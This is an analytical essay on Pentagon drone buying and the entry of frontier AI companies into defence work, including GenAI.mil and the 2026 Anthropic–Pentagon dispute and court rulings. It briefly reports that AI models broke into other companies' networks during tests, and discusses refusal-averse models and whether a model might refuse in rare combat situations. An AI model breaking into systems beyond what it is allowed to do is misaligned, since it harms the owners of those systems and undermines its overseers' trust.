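Deliveries were slow at first. By early June the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones, according to Tech Times, though *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, a Pentagon release carried by Alaska Native News that month, gives the full 30,000. Neros had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, and the other companies had shipped about 560. Those shipments already exceeded Replicator's reported total after two years, although many of Replicator's systems were larger and more complicated. The release also gives a target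 price of about $3,000 per drone, up from the $2,000 or less that Metz had hoped for in March. Ukraine pays between $500 and the low thousands.

The second round was harder. Each company had to deliver 120 armed drones in about five weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force also joined the trial. Metz had said its aim was "to knock down all the drones". Unlike most weapon trials, this one therefore included an opponent with its own reasons to make the weapon fail.

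Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that operators flew 1,858 sorties and all 11 models in the long-distance event reached 15 kilometres. Officials contrasted this with the 24% in the first round. Buyers who want their programme to succeed can choose favourable statistics, as sellers can. The drones had clearly improved, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because the June qualifier had already removed the weakest entrants. Companies faced the counter-drone systems in separate lanes, so the distance figure does not show how many drones would get through jamming.

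Perennial won the long-distance event and Neros the close-quarters one. A high rank was worth far more this time, as the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, including 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

The bomber round in Michigan took place on 13 November, and six of the eight finalists were Ukrainian. Swarm Defense, one of the other two, had built its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. A bomber has to survive many flights, and a prototype that new has had little time to show wear. Later that month the Pentagon announced another contest, worth up to $500 million, for long-range strike drones. It will hold the demonstration in March 2027 and have users check the results in June,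 according to Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge* (2026).

### The laser trial at Dugway

The counter-drone task force is also planning a contest at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah for lasers that shoot down drones. It chose seven teams from 13 written proposals, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. The teams range from Lockheed Martin to start-ups such as Aurelius Systems. They first obtain safety certificates and connect their lasers to the military's control systems. They then spend a week on checks at the range and, by mid-December 2026, fire at drones above and below the horizon.

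Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who runs the task force, wants a successful system to receive a purchase order immediately. This gives companies a strong reason to take part, but it also means a purchase could depend heavily on one event. Fog, rain and dust weaken a laser beam, so a success on a clear day in the desert would be much better evidence that a system works at bases in dry places than on ships or in northern Europe. One entrant, AeroVironment, already has an Army laser contract worth about $500 million, won in September.

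### A command for weapons already on order

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robots across the forces. The Pentagon has 11 such top-level commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the new command and will also try out what Hegseth called "warfighting acquisition", in which operators work directly with companies and products are tested in exercises or, where possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

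Under a memo of 30 November, the team was to give the services directions on careers in robotics by 4 December and discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year. The Pentagon is to propose a commander by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new command of this kind needs legislation, though the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

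The Pentagon is buying drones before it has settled the organisation and doctrine for using them. It placed its first Drone Dominance orders in spring 2026. At the March hearing, Major General Steven Marks, head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said the operators testing the drones would "ultimately" develop the doctrine, and the services would then train everyone else. The Pentagon is also seeking money faster than it is setting up its planned autonomous warfare command. It has asked for $54.6 billion for Marks's group in 2027, up from $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026).

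This order is easier to defend for cheap drones than it was for IVAS headsets. Metz expected units to use up most of the first drones in training within months, and troops who have plenty of drones to crash can work out what the drones are good for. Garrisons that stored Gatling guns with almost no ammunition could not experiment in this way. The Pentagon is also thinking about careers much sooner than it did with the Predator. But if Rosen is right, new job titles will matter only if the people who hold them get promoted, and that will take years to see.

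*On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026) presents Russia's Rubicon unit as a model. Rubicon buys its own drones, trains its own operators and develops tactics outside normal Russian doctrine. Marks concludes that the advantage comes both from having the technology and from organising to use it. He relies on public reporting about one unit, and his own group stood to gain from the argument, but Ukraine's experience with fast design changes supports it.

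Suppliers may also help decide what the forces ask for next. Hegseth chose Elon Musk of SpaceX and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, to lead a study of future warfare alongside the politician Newt Gingrich, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The study, due on 28 January 2027, will identify gaps in what the forces can do and propose solutions. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon, so the two men have less reason than the old council of senior officers to recommend a change of tactics instead of a purchase.

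## How frontier AI companies entered the defence market, 2023–2026

In mid-2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study whether large language models were reliable enough for military work. These models learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Frontier AI companies, which make the most capable models, had built them for civilian customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned all military use. Three years later, more than two million people used such models on a Pentagon website in a single week.

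### The companies drop their bans

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the second phrase in a rewrite. The new policy still forbade customers from using the models to develop weapons or injure people. OpenAI said it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and needed a policy that allowed it to discuss such projects.

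Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work was not weapons development, narrowly defined. OpenAI's first partnership with a weapons manufacturer came close to that kind of work. In December 2024 the company agreed to train models on Anduril's drone data to help "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The system would protect people from attack, but software that helps shoot down a drone is hard to separate from the weapon itself.

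Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, announced exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies in June 2024. That November it partnered with Palantir to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic says it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for other technologies meant mainly to injure people, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. It had made the promise after the 2018 protests over Project Maven, and Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* quotes the original wording. In *Responsible AI*, Google cited global competition and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". It now promises to assess whether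 a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its potential risks. Outsiders would find a breach of this rule harder to recognise than a breach of the old one, because it depends on how Google weighs benefits against risks.

### Four agreements and a small first payment

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 16 June 2025. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). All four were "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, each worth up to $200 million.

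The Pentagon committed only about 1% of that at first. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record for OpenAI's award, still showed $2 million committed at the end of March 2026, though the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement to June 2027. HigherGov lists almost the same sum for Anthropic's and Google's awards, and for a fourth under the name AIQ Phase, apparently xAI's. In October 2025, according to HigherGov, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training" alone. The Pentagon may pay for classified work through other agreements, so these records may not show everything the companies earned.

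Even the full $200 million was only 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Civilian customers and investors had paid to develop the models, so the AI companies needed the Pentagon much less than Palantir and Anduril had when they started. The AI companies could still hope for far larger orders later.

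OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about improving health care for service members, analysing purchasing data and defending computer networks. The Pentagon said in its notice the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains". An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's usage policy, including its ban on weapons, would still apply.

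In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to supply much more than software:

- **Prototypes.** The companies would build tools to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat.
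- **Briefings.** They would tell officials how well their models performed and what future models were likely to do. Google would also brief them on how adversaries used AI.
- **Strategy advice.** They would comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier AI.
- **Tabletop exercises.** Their engineers and policy staff would work through imagined situations with officials.
- **Risk forecasts.** They would predict the dangers of coming models, including their own.

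In return, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for buying AI. It could also give them data for testing models on military tasks. Later versions of the contracts added items that the government has blacked out. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company place engineers with military commands, including those in a theatre of war.

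The agreements let sellers help define what the Pentagon needed as well as supply it. Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to identify where frontier AI could "deliver the most impact" and then develop prototypes. A company doing this may well find a use that officials would have missed, but it has little reason to suggest a cheaper program.

### Advice from people with something to sell

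The contracts contain a reasonable argument for involving the companies early. Frontier developers know what their unreleased models can do, and the Pentagon wanted to learn this in time "to avoid strategic surprise". Outsiders can test a model once they have access to it, but an armed force that waits until then has less time to train people and prepare defences. Early warning is especially valuable when models improve within months, because a force may need longer than that just to write guidance.

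Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that the public needs independent assessments. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In her view, the companies' forecasts have contained little evidence and have emphasised risks that suit the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race.

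Her objection is strongest when a forecast would increase sales. If a company warns that China will soon have a comparable model, the Pentagon has another reason to buy, just as Mulliner's letters about Krupp gave the Admiralty a reason to order more guns. A company's warning about faults in its own model is more believable, because it could cost the company money. Khlaaf points out that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' networks during tests, and doubts that their makers should help design safeguards. But we know about these incidents partly because the companies sometimes disclose damaging information, as they did here.

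The Admiralty could compare Mulliner's claims with its attaché's reports, but the Pentagon has fewer people who can check a frontier company's claims. In February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings reported in Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

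In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an article about a disputed contract draft, Khlaaf also says that companies are gaining power over targeting and safeguards, which are ultimately the responsibility of states. This problem is separate from biased advice, because even an honest company could end up making choices about war that voters expect their government to make.

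On 13 June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab who had led research at OpenAI. Career officers usually serve for more than 15 years before becoming lieutenant colonels.

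OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement three days later. The timing looks bad but is weak evidence of favouritism, because CDAO, not the Army, made the award, and such agreements take time to negotiate. The commissions give the Army cheap advice from people who know the technology well. But an executive who has spent years building AI models may sincerely believe that most of the Army's problems need more AI.

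### Demonstrating a product with no single use

Testers can decide in advance what a rifle has to do, but nobody can test every use of a language model, which can draft a memo, translate an intercepted message or suggest a plan of attack. Companies therefore demonstrate a few uses and leave customers to find others.

In a pilot, a group of employees tries the model at work. OpenAI cites a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees spent about 105 fewer minutes a day on routine tasks. Trial accounts reach many more people. Morris, in *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Enterprise to the U.S. Government for $1*, describes an offer of ChatGPT Enterprise to every executive-branch agency for $1 each for a year. A trial account, like a free sample of a weapon, lets staff come to rely on a product before their agency has decided what it is worth.

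Companies also publish benchmark scores, which show how a model performed on a fixed set of tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon test models in realistic conditions and against the needs of particular missions, including extreme cases. Such tests would provide better evidence than a general score. The 2025 contracts allow the Pentagon to share its own benchmark data with the companies, which helps them improve their models. But if officials later test a model on the same data, it may do well because the company trained it on the answers.

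A company can also place engineers with users, as OpenAI's amendment allows. The engineers can find suitable tasks and correct faults quickly, much as drone manufacturers did in Ukraine. But results obtained this way show what the model can do with an expert nearby, and a unit without one may do worse.

Office pilots provide some evidence of how well AI would work in military planning and intelligence, which also involve a lot of reading and summarising. They provide much weaker evidence about choosing targets, partly because real targets may be rare among the reports a model sorts. Suppose a model sorts reports into those that describe a missile launcher and those that do not, and gets 95% of each kind right. On a test with 500 reports of each kind, it flags 475 that describe launchers and 25 that do not, so 95% of its flags are correct. Now suppose an analyst gives it 10,000 reports, of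 which only 100 describe launchers. With the same accuracy on each kind, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the others, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

An enemy may also plant false reports, which rarely happens in routine office work such as filling in travel forms. Someone who knows the subject can correct a bad memo before sending it, but an officer checking a list of targets, where a mistake may kill people, may have only minutes and no way to find out the truth.

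Use in war could provide better evidence, but outsiders and even the seller may not see it. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the models had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Brennan Center also questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs from companies to monitor how well their proprietary systems work.

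Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that, given the published results, the models covered by the four agreements would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. DefenseScoop also reported that some research and experimental contracts may not require a risk assessment. The models have improved much since then, so her judgement of their performance may be out of date. Her argument for testing them still applies, and rapid improvement makes testing more urgent, because a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about its replacement.

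### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, Pentagon staff saw a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI". It linked to GenAI.mil, a website that offered a government version of Google's Gemini. Some had not known it was coming, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The Pentagon counted a million GenAI.mil users after two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Users had also built more than 100,000 agents, which are versions of a model set up to carry out particular tasks (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

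On 31 August, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials had also planned to add Claude, but dropped the plan after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. All three models on the portal may handle sensitive but not classified information. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, says that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. Such tests can show that a system protects data, but not that its answers are correct.

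Officials have presented the growth as a success. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that the number of AI users had risen by 1,775%, from 80,000 to 1.5 million. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that 1.5 million is still less than half the workforce. It is also unclear how often these people used AI. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) calls them daily users, but other reports do not, and some of them may have logged in only once, out of curiosity. The weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is better evidence that the site has become part of people's work.

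There is also some evidence that the tools save time. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force that builds AI tools alongside military units, says that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time needed to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's work, and his figures do not account for the tools' mistakes. But with a reported saving of 85 hours, the cyber tool could be very useful even if its output needed hours of correction.

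Michael gave a more worrying example. He said AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had told a short-staffed team with such a report to write to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", according to Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Some of the 200 hours was probably wasted on formatting and repetition, but if staff also used that time to check facts, Congress may now get reports that nobody has properly checked.

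BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that in the first months some users liked the site for writing memos, slides and award recommendations, while others doubted it could do much more. Some officials worried about invented facts, bias and leaks. One called the site "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Offering three companies' models reduces this lock-in because staff can switch models for ordinary questions, but it helps less when a unit has built its routines around agents designed for one model.

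The Pentagon does not systematically collect evidence that could settle these arguments. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four start systematically recording what they learned from such purchases. Outsiders can see even less. The title of 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* suggests that the outlet received whole pages of redactions when it requested records of an Air Force test of generative AI.

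### Rules at each stage

The Pentagon had general principles for AI before it bought any of these models. In 2022 it adopted a plan with 64 tasks for putting those principles into practice. A 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a chatbot that helps an officer choose a target is not itself a weapon.

Guidance on language models developed more slowly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in November 2023 that most commercial models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. Task Force Lima approved the use of language models in December 2024, after almost 18 months, with technical and procedural precautions.

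| Date | The companies | The Pentagon's rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its general ban on military use | Task Force Lima is still studying the models |
| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril announce their partnership | Task Force Lima approves use with precautions; Marines already have orders to "distrust and verify all outputs" |
| July 2025 | Four companies have prototype agreements | The council that coordinates responsible AI has not met since late 2024 |
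| December 2025 | Google's Gemini opens GenAI.mil | The council is meeting again but has no charter |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join | 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April |

Rules on buying AI were also incomplete. In June 2023 GAO found no department-wide guidance, Inside Defense reported. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General concluded that CDAO still had to act on AI strategy and policy. The responsible AI council then stopped meeting as the Pentagon was negotiating with the frontier companies. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, so they may still have been considering the risks. But four parts of the department told GAO that during the break they had run into problems that more cooperation could have helped solve.

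None of this amounts to doctrine for using a frontier model in combat. Michael said in May 2026 that fighting was the department's main focus for AI, ahead of office work and intelligence. He also called applying each month's advances to the needs of troops "a fairly new concept" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). Hetrick's task force may help to develop that doctrine. It has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*), and soldiers who experiment with a tool can discover what it is good for. They will learn most about tasks they do every day, but most units do not choose bombing targets that often, and mistakes in choosing targets are much harder to notice than mistakes in a report.

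### Mistral and France

France chose a domestic supplier, Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. In February 2025 Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German manufacturer of military software and drones, to develop models that could help people and machines understand a battlefield and act on what they saw. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls.

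Mistral's models have generally been less capable than the best American ones, so France may be giving up some performance for independence. If a model runs on the defence ministry's computers, the supplier cannot easily withdraw it during a war or change it without the ministry's knowledge. French officials can also keep testing the same version for as long as they use it. They would still depend on Mistral for better models. A government that wants to support its national AI company may also be reluctant to publish a bad test result.

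## The 2026 dispute over who sets the limits on military AI

In the autumn of 2025, Pentagon officials and Anthropic discussed adding Anthropic's Claude models to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon was already using Claude through contractors' systems, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. Staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. The officials wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

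### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule, ordering officials in a memo on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such terms let the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. Officials had 180 days to make the change, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches purchasing law at George Washington University, thinks these constraints include refusals trained into a model as well as clauses in a contract.

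Hegseth's main argument was that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not always follow their developers' or users' intentions. The agency that handles purchasing for civilian departments later proposed a similar rule for those departments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. In a court brief, two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), made a similar argument about the huge collections of personal data that the Pentagon and other agencies hold. The worry about reliability could disappear if tests showed that a later model was good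 enough, but better models would increase the worry about surveillance because they can be used to work out more about a person from records that agencies may already hold legally.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That made sense only if the Pentagon badly needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to keep.

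### The designations

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that restriction.

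Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. They were narrower than his announcement, and mainly barred Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. He relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, while still negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company could alter Claude during an operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press.

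To explain what he meant by an approval role, Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, he had good reason to worry, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

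Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Anthropic gave the courts media reports that identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The official record does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal or that Claude could do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

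On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why Michael would want a contract with Anthropic if he expected the company to sabotage military systems, though officials often keep negotiating with suppliers they dislike.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for any lawful purpose. The terms it published on surveillance and autonomous weapons refer to laws and Pentagon policies, which OpenAI said would apply "as they exist today".

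Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott by OpenAI's users helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment that, consistent with applicable laws, bars anyone from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

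Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included the movements of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not meant to watch any of them. The amendment would be much stronger if it defined surveillance to cover such cases.

### Who interprets and enforces the limits

Anthropic wanted the contract itself to prohibit certain uses. OpenAI accepted a contract that refers to existing law, and says it also relies on technical controls.

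| Limit | Who interprets it | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | Vendor and Pentagon, then a court or other referee if they disagree | Vendor, by complaining, suing or withdrawing | Vendor may never learn of a breach |
| Reference to existing law | Pentagon, at least at first | Courts and Congress, usually afterwards | Pentagon can change its reading of the law |
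| Technical controls kept by the vendor | Vendor | Vendor's software and staff, before or during use | Pentagon may demand their removal |

Anthropic had very little power to enforce its ban, so the ban depended mostly on Pentagon staff choosing to obey it. Anthropic could not see what they asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model after handing it over. The government version had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

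A company that discovers a breach does not have good options either. Under a standard federal contract, it usually has to keep working and ask for money later. Other transaction agreements, like the one Anthropic signed in July 2025, fall outside the law on contract disputes, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to end the agreement, but only after the Pentagon has used the model in the way the company objected to.

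Citing existing law in a contract adds less than it seems to, because that law already binds the government. But if the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the phrase "as they exist today" in OpenAI's contract might still hold it to the old one. Tillipman points out that nobody can judge this without the full text, which OpenAI has not published.

Of these limits, only technical controls can stop a use before it happens. OpenAI says it runs its models only in the cloud, controls the software that checks requests, and has security-cleared staff involved. But a control could block a lawful use, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's control or the Pentagon's right to any lawful use would then prevail under the contract. Altman told employees he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

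If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI having this power, but punished Anthropic partly because Anthropic might interfere. The difference may be that Altman told his staff they "do not get to make operational decisions", while Anthropic insisted on two limits regardless of what the Pentagon thought the law allowed.

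### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

The Pentagon also tried to reduce how often OpenAI's models refuse requests. The Intercept obtained a version of the company's contract containing a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it.

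Some evidence suggests that the document with the disputed wording was the final contract, not a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. In a separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer also confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

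A draft and a final version can share a number, so OpenAI's account is possible. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI accepted. The Pentagon could probably settle the question by releasing the clause it signed.

The request may have had a legitimate purpose. People who study diseases or explosives for the government have good reasons to ask questions that a civilian model might refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But a model trained to refuse as little as possible may also help with the few requests that its developer had good reason to block.

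### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. It filed one in Lin's court in California. It filed the other directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because the second law lets companies challenge an exclusion there, as Anna Hickey explained in the legal publication Lawfare.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
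| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Similar acts, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |

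Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that open disagreement over a contract was not sabotage. She also noted that the government's argument kept changing. In a statement of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of updates, and government lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many other software suppliers could do the same. She pointed out that the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

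Lin struck down the designation under Section 3252 and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to an order stopping the agencies from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's instructions. She left the Pentagon free to choose other vendors instead of Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, even if it does so openly and with "noble intentions". He wrote that Anthropic had been willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. He accepted that Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case was reasonable.

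The two courts disagree less about the technology than they appear to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. Katsas relied on the possibility that Anthropic could train a later version differently. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each version before using it. Such tests should catch a model that often refuses ordinary requests, but they could easily miss one that refuses only in a rare situation. That is a valid concern about Claude, but it applies to every company that trains a model for the Pentagon.

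Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive acts. At the May hearing, she said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could reach well beyond AI, perhaps covering a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills.

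The courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive. Katsas thought the Pentagon had not retaliated against Anthropic's views, because it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Lin observed that it had tolerated the usage restrictions for years too. Since it had tolerated both, neither the views nor the restrictions alone can explain why the government acted when it did. In early 2026 the Pentagon made its new terms compulsory and Anthropic began to argue with it in public, and either change could have been the cause. Lin had more evidence of anger to consider, because her case also covered the posts in which Trump called Anthropic "woke" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance".

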